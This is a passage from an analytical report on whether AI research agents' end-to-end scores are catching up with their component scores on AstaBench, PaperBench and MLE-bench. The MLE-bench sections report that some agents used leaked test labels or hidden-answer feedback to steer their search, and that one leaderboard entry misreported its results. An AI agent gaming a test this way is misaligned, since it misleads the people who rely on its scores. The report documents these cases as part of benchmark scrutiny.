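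The scores for SUPER-Expert and CORE-Bench-Hard lie between these two extremes in log-odds. Both benchmarks give the agent existing research code and mainly test whether it can get that code to run, so agents improved more at running code than at writing short pieces of it. From o3 to GPT-5, however, SUPER-Expert rose from 16.3% to 41.1%, while CORE-Bench-Hard fell from 56.8% to 45.9%, a drop of four tasks out of 37. On Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the organisers now call the original benchmark solved, after a run of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness.

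### The same models in another harness

Bragg and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 in Smolagents Coder, a harness in which the model acts by writing Python code instead of calling tools one at a time. The next table shows the gap between DS-1000 and each set of end-to-end tasks.

| Harness and end-to-end test | Points, GPT-4o | Points, GPT-5 | Log-odds, GPT-4o | Log-odds, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
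| ReAct, E2E-Bench-Hard | 42.3 | 35.9 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| ReAct, E2E-Bench | 42.1 | 48.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Smolagents Coder, E2E-Bench-Hard | 11.7 | 45.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Smolagents Coder, E2E-Bench | 11.4 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The gap narrowed in only one of the four comparisons when measured in points, and in three when measured in log-odds. For Smolagents Coder on the harder tasks, it widened on both measures.

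That widening probably has more to do with the coding score than with research. GPT-4o solved 43.7% of the DS-1000 problems in ReAct but only 16.8% in Smolagents Coder, at 14 times the cost per problem. Other weaker models also did worse in Smolagents Coder, with Claude 3.5 Haiku falling from 54.1% to 9.9%, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored within three points of their ReAct results. Smolagents Coder seems to have understated GPT-4o's coding ability, which made the gap look small in 2024 and left more room for it to grow. The ReAct comparison is therefore more trustworthy, though a difference of six points in either direction is weak evidence.

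GPT-5's results also varied widely between harnesses. On SUPER-Expert, it scored 41.1% in ReAct and 3.6% in Smolagents Coder. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned the model for ReAct-style work, making it less able to adapt to other harnesses. That would explain its lower scores in Smolagents Coder on SUPER-Expert and CORE-Bench-Hard, but not its higher score there on E2E-Bench (62.8%, against 30.0% in ReAct). On SUPER-Expert, GPT-5 spent $0.08 per task in Smolagents Coder and $0.59 in ReAct, so it may have stopped too early. Comparing GPT-5 in one harness with GPT-4o in the other could therefore produce almost any trend.

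### From one completed task in 40 to four

Bragg and colleagues give full-completion rates for only two agents besides Faker. Panda, running on Claude Sonnet 4, completed one of the 40 tasks in E2E-Bench-Hard (about 3%). It makes a plan, then writes, runs and revises code for each step. CodeScientist, which builds experiments from a library of ready-made code, also completed one task, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the simpler tasks, CodeScientist completed two and Panda none, even though Panda had the higher average score (70.5% against 65.3%). With counts this low, a single rubric item can change which of two agents ranks higher.

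*Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Zhejiang University, reports a score of 81.6% and four complete tasks out of 40. Qiushi Engine is a harness that plans an experiment, builds it, runs and repairs the code, and checks the report against the files. In this test it used a preview version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model and averaged 9.7 hours and 505 model calls per task.

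The next table compares full completion on E2E-Bench-Hard with pⁿ, using the average item score for p and 12.7 for n.

| Agent | Average item score | Tasks completed | Completion predicted by pⁿ | Per-step reliability implied by completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScientist | 64.5% | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0.4% | 74.8% |
| Panda | 68.2% | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0.8% | 74.8% |
| Qiushi Engine | 81.6% | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7.6% | 83.4% |

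From Panda to Qiushi Engine, the average item score rose by 13.4 points and full completion by 7.5, so the gap widened from 65.7 to 71.6 points. It narrowed as a ratio, from 27 to 8, and in log-odds, from 4.4 to 3.7. These comparisons rest on very few completed tasks, one for Panda and four for Qiushi Engine. If the two agents were equally likely to complete a task, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.36 by Fisher's exact test. An agent would need to complete eight of the 40 tasks to differ from Panda at the usual 5% level. The rise in the average score is well outside the margin of error.

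The completion rates are consistent with the formula. With a 0.8% chance of completing each task, Panda would complete at least one of 40 about a quarter of the time. The formula predicts three complete tasks for Qiushi Engine, which completed four. These results show no sign that agents do worse on whole projects than their item scores predict, or that Qiushi Engine is especially good at finishing projects. Full completion rose because the agent met more of the individual requirements.

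Li and colleagues list the number of items met on every task, which allows a closer test. Qiushi Engine met 416 of 507 items, or 82.1%. The expected column below shows the result if it met each item independently with that probability, given the actual number of items in each task.

| Items missed | Tasks expected | Actual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 8 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 11 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 12 |
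| 4 or more | 7.4 | 5 |

The match is surprisingly close. Successes on EXP-Bench and in METR's repeated runs were concentrated on certain tasks, but Qiushi Engine's misses on E2E-Bench-Hard were spread fairly evenly. One likely reason is that many of the rubrics contain the same mixture of easy and hard requirements. For example, the agent usually implemented the main method but often left out repeated runs. The opposite effects of variation within tasks and between tasks may therefore roughly cancel out here.

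A small rise in average score can now produce a large rise in full completion. Qiushi Engine missed exactly one item on each of eight tasks. If it had met those eight items, full completion would have tripled to 30%, while the average score would have risen by only 1.5 points.

The same steepness makes the count sensitive to grading errors. If the judge was wrong as often as in the check by Bragg and colleagues, about 40 of its 507 verdicts were wrong, or about one per task. The true number of fully completed tasks could then be noticeably higher or lower than four.

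### What else changed between Panda and Qiushi Engine

Qiushi Engine scored 13 points higher than Panda, but it used a different model and a different harness, so the gain could come entirely from either one or from both. Panda scored 68.2% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 39.3% with GPT-4.1, a 29-point difference from the model alone. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.9% in ReAct, so moving it to Panda also added 29 points, at 17 times the cost. Qiushi Engine and Panda cost about the same per task, at $15.21 and $14.49 respectively.

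The test conditions also differed. AstaBench has a standard set of tools, but Qiushi Engine used its own, as Panda did. Li and colleagues ran it through its web interface and chose one of four modes, such as "coding" or "discovery", for each task. Average scores in the three modes they used more than once were within about a point of each other, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the choice, because they picked the mode to suit the task.

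Li and colleagues also used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than the original AstaBench results. They say that it regraded the other agents on the leaderboard too, and the leaderboard scores support this. Their snapshot from 4 September 2026 lists Panda at 56.5% instead of 68.2%, CodeScientist at 55.8% instead of 64.5%, and GPT-5 in ReAct at 38.2% instead of 42.1%. The costs match those from 2025 to a tenth of a cent, so these are almost certainly the same runs with new grades.

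If so, a new judge lowered Panda's score by 11.7 points, nearly as much as the apparent improvement from Panda to Qiushi Engine. Under the newer grades, that improvement is 25 points. Panda's full-completion figure, which Li and colleagues compare with their own 10%, still comes from the original grading. Regrading might leave Panda with no complete tasks, since pⁿ at 56.5% is below 0.1%. The change of judge therefore probably makes the rise in both scores look smaller than it was. It also makes it impossible to calculate exactly how the gap between them changed.

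### Newer entries on the leaderboard

The September 2026 snapshot includes several models released after GPT-5. The best of them ran in a version of ReAct customised by the Allen Institute for AI, which runs the leaderboard.

| Agent | E2E-Bench-Hard score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine, DeepSeek V4 Pro preview | 81.6% | $15.21 |
| ReAct, Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.5% | $11.45 |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.2% | $5.56 |
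| ReAct, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.9% | $6.05 |
| ReAct, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 38.8% | $1.97 |
| ReAct, GPT-5 (August 2025) | 38.2% | $0.58 |

The trend from GPT-4o to GPT-5 did not continue with GPT-5.5, which scored less than a point higher than GPT-5 at more than three times the cost. Anthropic's models did much better in ReAct than Claude Sonnet 4 had in 2025, when it scored 38.9% under the older judge. The harness may differ across these comparisons. Li and colleagues describe all the ReAct entries as customised, but GPT-5's cost matches that of the original run in the plain version.

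Li and colleagues give no full-completion rates for the newer ReAct agents. At 65.5% per item, Claude Opus 4.7 would complete about one task in 200, so it would most likely complete none of the 40 tasks. An agent could therefore gain more than 20 points on the average score between 2025 and 2026 without a visible change in full completion, while a further gain of about 15 points would add several completed tasks. The snapshot also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the models most likely to have reached the range of scores where full completion rises quickly.

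## Has replicating a whole paper caught up with writing its code?

AstaBench provides both component and end-to-end scores for at least one 2026 agent. On PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, the best published score for writing the code rose from 43% in 2025 to 93% in August 2026. Scores on the full test, where the code also has to run and reproduce the paper's results, are hard to find for any 2026 model, so published scores cannot show whether PaperBench's gap has narrowed. Given the rubric weights, the gap could now be anywhere from zero to about 42 points, compared with 19 in 2025.

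### What the full test adds to writing code

Starace and colleagues took their 20 papers from the spotlight and oral presentations at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors. The agent receives the paper and a list of clarifications, but not the rubric, and it may not look at the authors' code. It submits a code repository with a script that should regenerate the paper's results. The testers run that script on a fresh machine with one graphics processor, so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. They allowed 12 hours for this step, but the agents' scripts finished in five and a half minutes on average.

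The rubric for one paper, on predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update, shows how the three types of item differ. A code-development item requires code that generates a model's predictions on a particular data set and grades them. An execution item requires the script to have evaluated one forecasting method in every configuration and recorded the scores. A result-match item requires those scores to show that the method gets worse without one of its terms. The judge receives the source code but not the log or output files when grading a code-development item, and the reverse when grading a result-match item.

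The rubrics contain 3,674 code items, 4,076 execution items and 566 result items, but the mix varies widely between papers. A paper on training neural networks to solve differential equations accounts for 1,815 of the execution items, and the paper on forgetting accounts for 872 of the code items. Each paper still counts equally in the final average, and a paper's score depends on the weights of its items rather than their number.

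PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper variant that needs no GPU, because nobody runs the code and the judge grades only the code items. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt by o1 on the full test cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, before grading. They expected Code-Dev to halve that cost, and it made grading about 85% cheaper. They recommended it only as a noisy first indication, because o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, which means one score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other.

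### The gap in 2025

Starace and colleagues used two harnesses. BasicAgent lets a model end its run early, and most models did. IterativeAgent removes that option and prompts the model to take one small step at a time. The table gives percentage scores for each type of item and for the full test. AI runs lasted up to 12 hours unless marked otherwise.

| Agent | Code | Execution | Results | Full score |
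|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BasicAgent | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1, BasicAgent | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 16.1 |
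| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| Machine-learning PhDs, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

Using IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, 19 points above its 24.4% on the full benchmark. It scored 4.5% on the items that require the code to run and matched none of the papers' results.

The table also compares GPT-4o and o1 on the same tasks, with the same harness (BasicAgent) and judge, though both models date from 2024. From GPT-4o to o1, the gap between the code score and the full score widened from 3.6 to 6.3 points, but narrowed from 1.9 to 1.5 as a ratio and from 0.7 to 0.5 in log-odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote much more correct code than o1 in this harness but ran less of it successfully, and its gap was 14.4 points.

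People also scored lower on results than on code, and their gap was larger in points than any model's. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning and collected three attempts at each of four papers. The 41.4% score uses the best attempt at each of three papers after 48 hours of work. The attempt at the fourth paper ended at 24 hours. On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%. It was ahead at first but mostly stopped improving after an hour, and the participants passed it after about a day. Even their best attempts scored only 8.9% on results, compared with 72.4% on code. Some of the gap on PaperBench therefore comes from the difficulty of matching published results with one graphics processor and limited time, which affects people as well as AI.

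### What developers reported later

OpenAI kept using the full test in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It used only the ten of the 20 papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and did not let the models browse the web. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025), that model scored higher than GPT-5.1 and set a record among the company's models. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The setting for how long the models reason was extra high in November and high in December. With ten papers and different settings, a one-point difference is no evidence that GPT-5.2 was worse at replication.

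Other developers published Code-Dev scores. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the technical report for an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes scores for three competing models. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published scores for five models in August 2026.

| Model | Code-Dev score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43.4% | Starace and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.1% | Kimi Team, February 2026 |
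| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | Kimi Team, February 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7% | Kimi Team, February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | Kimi Team, February 2026 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% | Qwen, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% | Qwen, August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | Qwen, August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | Qwen, August 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | Qwen, August 2026 |

These scores are easy to mistake for full PaperBench scores. The Kimi Team's report labels its row "PaperBench (CodeDev)", but PT68's *Kimi K2.5*, a copy of the model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the same numbers under "PaperBench". Qwen's table also uses the label "PaperBench" and mentions Code-Dev mode only in a footnote. A reader who missed the footnote could compare Qwen's 93.0% with o1's 24.4% and conclude that whole-paper replication scores had nearly quadrupled. The correct comparison is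 with o1's Code-Dev score of 43.4% or, since Qwen used BasicAgent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35.4% on code items.

The rise in code scores is too large for a change of judge or harness to explain all of it. Qwen reports a 28-point jump between two successive versions of its model under the same test conditions. The order of the top models means much less. Code-Dev is the only one of the 12 coding tests in Qwen's table on which Qwen3.8-Max comes first. The top three scores span about four points, and Qwen notes that some of Fable 5's results may come from a fallback model. Code-Dev is also close to saturation.

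GPT-5.2 comes closest to having comparable code and full scores, but the Kimi Team measured its code score, while OpenAI measured its full score on only ten papers and with a different reasoning setting. None of the models above 80% has both scores. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for paper-replication tests, but they evidently did not count the Code-Dev scores, which were already public.

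Cost is a likely reason for the imbalance. A developer that wants to compare five models, with three runs each on 20 papers, has to pay for 300 attempts. The full test also requires it to supply graphics processors for every attempt and run every finished script again. Code-Dev also gives developers a higher score to report, though these reports don't show that this influenced their choice.

### What a code score implies about the full score

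We can estimate the missing scores from the rubric weights. Let w be the share of the weight on code items, c an agent's score on them, and r its weighted average score on the execution and result items. The full score is then w × c + (1 − w) × r. The gap between the code score and the full score is (1 − w) × (c − r), so it depends on how far the agent's execution and result score falls below its code score.

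The 2025 scores are enough to estimate w, the weight of code in the full score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in BasicAgent scored 35.4% on code, between 0.7% and 1.8% on execution and results, and 21.0% overall, which is possible only if w is 57–59%. The 12-hour run of o1 in IterativeAgent gives 51–56%. A least-squares fit to the ten AI rows gives 55% and reproduces each full score to within one percentage point. The fit splits the other 45% into 33% for execution and 12% for results, but that split is uncertain because the models scored almost nothing on results.

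Weighting each type of item by its share of the total would be misleading. Code makes up only 44% of the items, and these weights would give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a full score of 16.5%.

If code carries 55% of the weight, Qwen3.8-Max's 93% on code would give it a full score of 51% if it scored nothing on running and results, and 93% if it did as well on those as on code. The code score is a reasonable ceiling for the other items because no agent or person in the 2025 table did better on them than on code. The same calculation gives 49–89% for Claude Fable 5 and 35–64% for Kimi K2.5. Varying the weight of code between 50% and 60% moves the lower limit for Qwen3.8-Max to between 47% and 56%.

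The lower limit shows a weakness in the full score, because an agent could earn about 51% by writing excellent code without getting a single experiment to work. The best PhD attempts earned 41.4%, although on three papers whose rubrics seem to put less weight on code. If a developer publishes a full score of 50% or 60% for a 2026 model, it will look like a large advance on 2025 but could still mean that the model reproduces very little. Separate scores for each type of rubric item would be far more informative.

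Starace and colleagues also fitted a line to o1's results, in which the full score equals 0.45 times the Code-Dev score plus 5 points. The line is not useful for extrapolating to later models, because o1 could hardly run anything and later models run their code more successfully. For a Code-Dev score of 93%, it gives a full score of 47%, which is below the 51% that the code alone should earn.

### How much running would have to improve

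Rearranging the formula gives the scores on running and results that a model with a 93% code score would need for its gap to be smaller than in 2025. The first baseline below is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run in the same harness as Qwen. The second is o1 in IterativeAgent, the best 12-hour AI run in 2025.

| Measure of the gap | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap | Score needed on running and results | o1's gap | Score needed on running and results |
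|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.7 | 9% | 1.8 | 3% |
| Points | 14.4 | 61% | 19.0 | 51% |
| Log-odds | 0.7 | 79% | 0.9 | 75% |

The gap has very probably narrowed when measured as the ratio of the code score to the full score. A model needs only 9% on the remaining items for that to be true, and the SUPER-Expert results suggest that agents got much better at running research code. But the ratio is a weak test because the full score includes the code score, so the ratio can't go much above 1.8 however badly an agent does on everything else.

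Whether whole-paper replication has caught up, in points or in log-odds, depends on the mid-2026 models' score on running the code and matching the results, which nobody has published. A score of 61% would be far above the 2025 models' scores, about three times what the best PhD attempts achieved on execution alone, and seven times what they achieved on results. Such a score isn't implausible for a mid-2026 model, since these models beat the PhDs' code score by 16 to 21 points. But because it would be so far above the PhDs' scores on execution and results, near-perfect code is poor evidence that whole-paper replication has caught up.

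### Where the estimate could go wrong

These limits assume that an agent would write equally good code in the full test, and that both versions would use the same judge and the same papers.

The first assumption has some support. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 43.3% on the code items of the full test, so having to run its code made almost no difference to how much of it the judge accepted. This may not hold for later models. A model that spends hours running experiments has less time to write code, but it also finds mistakes it would otherwise have left in.

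The difference in judges is a bigger concern, since Starace and colleagues used o3-mini and Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6. In the original study's check against human graders, o3-mini was least accurate on code, which is what Code-Dev keeps. Its F1 score was 0.72 on code, compared with 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on results. This makes sense, since a judge can read a result off a log but has to work out whether unfamiliar code would do what the paper describes. On AstaBench, a change of judge apparently moved one agent's score by almost 12 points. If o3-mini would have given Qwen3.8-Max 83% instead of 93%, the lower limit on the model's full score would fall from 51% to 46%. The model would then need 51% rather than 61% on execution and results to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap in points.

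The weight given to code varies between papers. The PhDs' scores imply that it is only 40–51% for the three papers they attempted. The 55% estimate is an average over all 20 papers, so it may not hold for the ten in OpenAI's subset.

The papers also date from 2024, and most of their authors put their code online. PaperBench prohibits agents from visiting those repositories, and Starace and colleagues set the scores of 10 out of 646 runs to zero for doing so, but a model could still remember code from its training. Starace and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have affected the models of the time but warned that it could inflate the scores of later ones. Remembered code would probably raise the code score more than the results score, because the public repositories are often incomplete and lack the script that PaperBench requires. If models did remember the code, part of the rise to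 93% would reflect familiarity with these 20 papers rather than skill at implementing new ones.

### Replicating one figure at a time

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer replication test, with 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers. Each task hides one results figure, and the agent has an hour and a seventh of a high-end graphics processor to reproduce it. If the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim. The judge can inspect and rerun the code. It compares the new figure with the original and also scores the design of the experiment, the use of computing time and the agent's honesty.

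The test doesn't score code separately, so it can't measure the gap directly, but it does offer a way to hold code writing roughly constant. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, to direct OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5. On 68 tasks from papers outside its training set, Faraday's average score was 8% higher than the same coding agent's when working alone, and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's. Rewriting the coding agent's instructions closed little of the difference. Faraday was better at building the mechanism a paper describes instead of hard-coding the expected output, and at shrinking an experiment while still testing what it was meant to test. So in mid-2026, a strong coding model was still losing marks on whole replications for reasons other than its ability to write code.

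The size of that advantage is less certain. Falck and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge in both training and the final test, so Faraday may have partly learned what this judge rewards. Human experts also preferred Faraday's attempts, but they compared attempts on which the judge had already favored Faraday. The short time limit also matters, because an agent that can wait a day for a training run has less need to design a good small experiment and more opportunity to find out that its code doesn't work.

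## On which benchmarks did the end-to-end score catch up?

Recent end-to-end scores are available for CORE-Bench and MLE-bench but not for PaperBench, so we can't tell whether PaperBench's gap has closed. On CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind published papers, the best end-to-end score rose from 21% in 2024 to 95% in late 2025, so any remaining gap is at most 5 points. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions, the best agents won medals in 17% of attempts in 2024 and around 70% in 2026. The gap in points shrank there too, but only because the component score had reached its maximum of 100%.

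### From a valid file to a medal

In each MLE-bench competition, the agent receives a description and a data set, trains a model, and submits predictions for test examples whose answers it isn't supposed to see. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) awards medals by Kaggle's rules. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% if fewer than 250 teams entered, the top 100 if 250 to 999 did, and the top 10% if 1,000 or more did. By October 2024, only nine people had won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions.

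The component score is the valid-submission rate. *MLEvolve* (2026), which describes one of the newer agents, defines it as the percentage of tasks on which the agent's file passes format and correctness checks. This is a low bar, because a file with bad predictions can still be valid. Agents can also check their file as often as they like, with a tool that returns error messages but no score. Even so, in 2024 o1-preview submitted a file in 98.4% of attempts but a valid one in only 82.8%. Chan and colleagues found that agents often didn't use the tool, although the prompt encouraged them to.

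The rate of valid submissions is a poor guide to their quality. *MLE-World* (2026) compares two agents on 17 of the competitions. One made valid submissions more often than the other (96.1% vs. 78.4% of the time) but won gold less often (5.9% vs. 11.8%). Medals are also sensitive to tiny differences in score. In a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so a submission that scores 0.99996 wins no medal.

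### The gap from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's public leaderboard gives medal rates but not valid-submission rates. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) reports both for three newer agents. The 2024 results below come from Chan and colleagues, who ran both models in AIDE, a harness designed for Kaggle competitions. The last column shows the largest gap possible at each medal rate.

| Agent | Valid | Medal | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds | Largest possible gap in points |
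|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4o (2024) | 54.9% | 8.7% | 46.2 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 91.3 |
| AIDE, o1-preview (2024) | 82.8% | 16.9% | 65.9 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 83.1 |
| Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 96.9% | 43.6% | 53.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 56.4 |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 100% | 65.3% | 34.7 | 1.5 | not finite | 34.7 |
| Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro (2026) | 100% | 70.7% | 29.3 | 1.4 | not finite | 29.3 |

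The Pro² Agent row comes from a single 24-hour run. The agent's developers also report 57 medals out of 75 (76.0%), apparently from a run with a different time budget.

In percentage points, the gap widened by 20 between GPT-4o and o1-preview and has since fallen by more than half. As a ratio, it narrowed at every step. There is no good evidence that it narrowed in log-odds. By that measure it was still widening in 2025, and it has no finite value for the two newest agents because both always produced a valid file. An agent with a perfect record on 75 competitions could still have a true valid rate as low as 96%. At that rate, the log-odds gap for Pro² Agent would be 2.3, barely below GPT-4o's, and at any higher rate it would be larger.

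The gap in points widened between the first two rows, the only ones with the same harness. In the later rows, the model, harness and hardware all change at once.

### How much of the narrowing the ceiling forced

The valid rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap can be no larger than 100 points minus the medal rate. Pro² Agent's valid rate is 100%, so its gap of 29.3 points is the largest possible, and the fall from 65.9 points came entirely from the rise in the medal rate. As a share of the largest possible gap for each agent's medal rate, the gap has grown, from 51% for GPT-4o to 79% for o1-preview, 95% for Famou-Agent, and 100% for the two newest agents, MLEvolve and Pro² Agent.

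The narrowing still reflects a real improvement, because the medal rate could have stayed flat. The share of valid files that win medals (the medal rate divided by the valid rate) rose from 16% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1-preview to 45% for Famou-Agent and 71% for Pro² Agent. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, the medal rate almost doubled, mostly because the number of valid files rose by half. After o1-preview, that number could rise by at most another fifth, so nearly all of the later gain in the medal rate came from better predictions.

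Comparing the medal rate with the rate of beating the median human entrant, a higher bar than making a valid submission, avoids the ceiling. GPT-4o beat the median in 14.4% of attempts, 5.7 percentage points above its medal rate. The difference was 12.5 points for o1-preview, 10.7 for MLEvolve and 13.3 for Pro² Agent. Beating the median is a weaker form of winning a medal, not a component of the work, but the difference has not narrowed since o1-preview, which supports the view that the main gap fell because of the ceiling.

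### Easy and hard competitions

Chan and colleagues sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time to train models. The 22 low-complexity competitions take under two hours, the 38 medium ones two to ten, and the 15 high ones more than ten. These are the medal rates on the leaderboard, whose overall figures for the 2024 models differ slightly from those in the original paper.

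| Agent | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4o (October 2024) | 18.6% | 3.1% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| AIDE, o1-preview (October 2024) | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro (February 2026) | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 3 Pro (February 2026) | 80.3% | 64.0% | 42.2% | 64.4% |
| Disarray, four models (February 2026) | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

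From o1-preview to Famou-Agent 2.0, scores rose most on the medium-complexity competitions, by 56 points (3.0 in log-odds), and least on the high-complexity ones, by 31 points (1.7 in log-odds). If Famou-Agent 2.0 produced valid files for every competition, its gap would be 20 points on the low-complexity competitions and 58 on the high-complexity ones. The end-to-end score has come much closer to catching up on work that takes a person an hour or two than on work that takes more than a day.

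Disarray's results look different. It leads Famou-Agent 2.0 by 29 points on the hardest competitions and by only 9 to 11 on the others, but there are reasons not to treat Disarray as the state of the art.

### Disarray and the hidden test set

Disarray combines Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, so its 77.8% is not a score for any one model. It also has a tick in the leaderboard's column for known leakage, which, according to the footnote, means its developers said it uses leaked test labels. According to warlockee (2026), who submitted a rival agent in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, OpenAI later moved Disarray to a separate table because it had used feedback from the test set.

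Two kinds of leak could affect the scores, to different degrees. The first is faulty data in some competitions. In one, the agent has to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, but a data field names the person who gave the pizza. OpenAI lists four competitions with leaks of this kind. Four of the 75 competitions are worth 5.3 points, so these faults can explain only a small part of the rise since 2024.

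Feedback from the test set can raise the score on every competition. LoongFlow, an agent from a team at Baidu, scored 62.7% in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model. In the discussion of hundredwz's *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (2026), the user AtrixTang objected that LoongFlow graded each attempt against the hidden answers and used the result to decide which attempts to develop further. Human entrants have to choose their final submission without knowing its score on the hidden data, and some choose a model that does well only on the data they had. An agent that uses test scores to guide its search avoids this risk, and it learns more about the answers the longer it runs. The objection is sound, and OpenAI eventually moved LoongFlow to the separate table as well. Users of the benchmark have also accused Famou-Agent of searching on test scores, but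 its developers replied that it takes feedback only from a separate validation set.

Leaving out all three agents lowers the best score from early 2026, but not by enough to change the trend. AIBuildAI, with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 63.1%, Google's MARS+ scored 62.7%, and MLEvolve scored 61.3%. These agents come from different teams and use different harnesses, and each won medals more than three times as often as o1-preview did in AIDE.

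OpenAI stopped accepting new leaderboard entries on 24 April 2026. The entry that warlockee submitted in May, for an agent called Orze, shows how much checking such entries need. It lists medals in 20 of the 22 low-complexity competitions, but it omits the official competition on New York taxi fares, where Orze won no medal, and includes a gold medal from a competition outside the official set. Orze won medals in 19 of the official 22.

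### Old competitions, new tools and more computing time

The competitions are public and winners often publish their methods, so a model's training data may describe the solutions. Chan and colleagues tested whether this had raised GPT-4o's scores. Its medal rate was nearly the same when they rewrote the descriptions to disguise the competitions (8.4%, against 8.5% for the originals), and it did no better on competitions whose web pages seemed familiar to it. They did not claim that these results would hold for later models.

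A dispute over a 2026 entry shows why that caution was reasonable. The company Dalpha submitted an agent called CobraAgent with a medal rate of 79.1%, which would have been the highest on the leaderboard. One of its medals was for AI4Code, a competition to put the shuffled parts of a programming notebook back in order. CobraAgent scored between 0.855 and 0.861, above the bronze threshold of 0.853. No other agent had passed 0.836. In the thread under BenMyoung's *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, another user identified six design choices in the published code that match the competition's winning solution from 2022. Dalpha says that its agent did not search the web, and the user acknowledged that a model could have reproduced the method from its training data. OpenAI has not added the entry to the leaderboard.

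Today's agents can also build on better pretrained models than the human entrants had, while the medal thresholds are still based on those entrants' scores. This makes medals easier to win but doesn't make valid files easier to produce, so it narrows the gap even if the agents' research skill hasn't improved.

Computing time also matters. In the original tests, each agent had 24 hours and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. GPT-4o's medal rate was about the same with no graphics processor (9.1%), one (8.7%) or two (10.2%), and rose only to 11.8% with 100 hours instead of 24. Newer agents make better use of extra time. PiEvolve won medals in 52.0% of attempts with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24, using the same models. Leaderboard entries used 12 to 36 hours, on hardware ranging from a single older processor to two Nvidia H100s, which are several times faster.

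Some published scores also combine the results of several attempts. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%), but it counts a competition if any of three runs won a medal, so this figure is not comparable with Pro² Agent's 70.7% from one run. With six attempts at each competition, GPT-4o matched o1-preview's score from one attempt.

### MLE-Bench Revised

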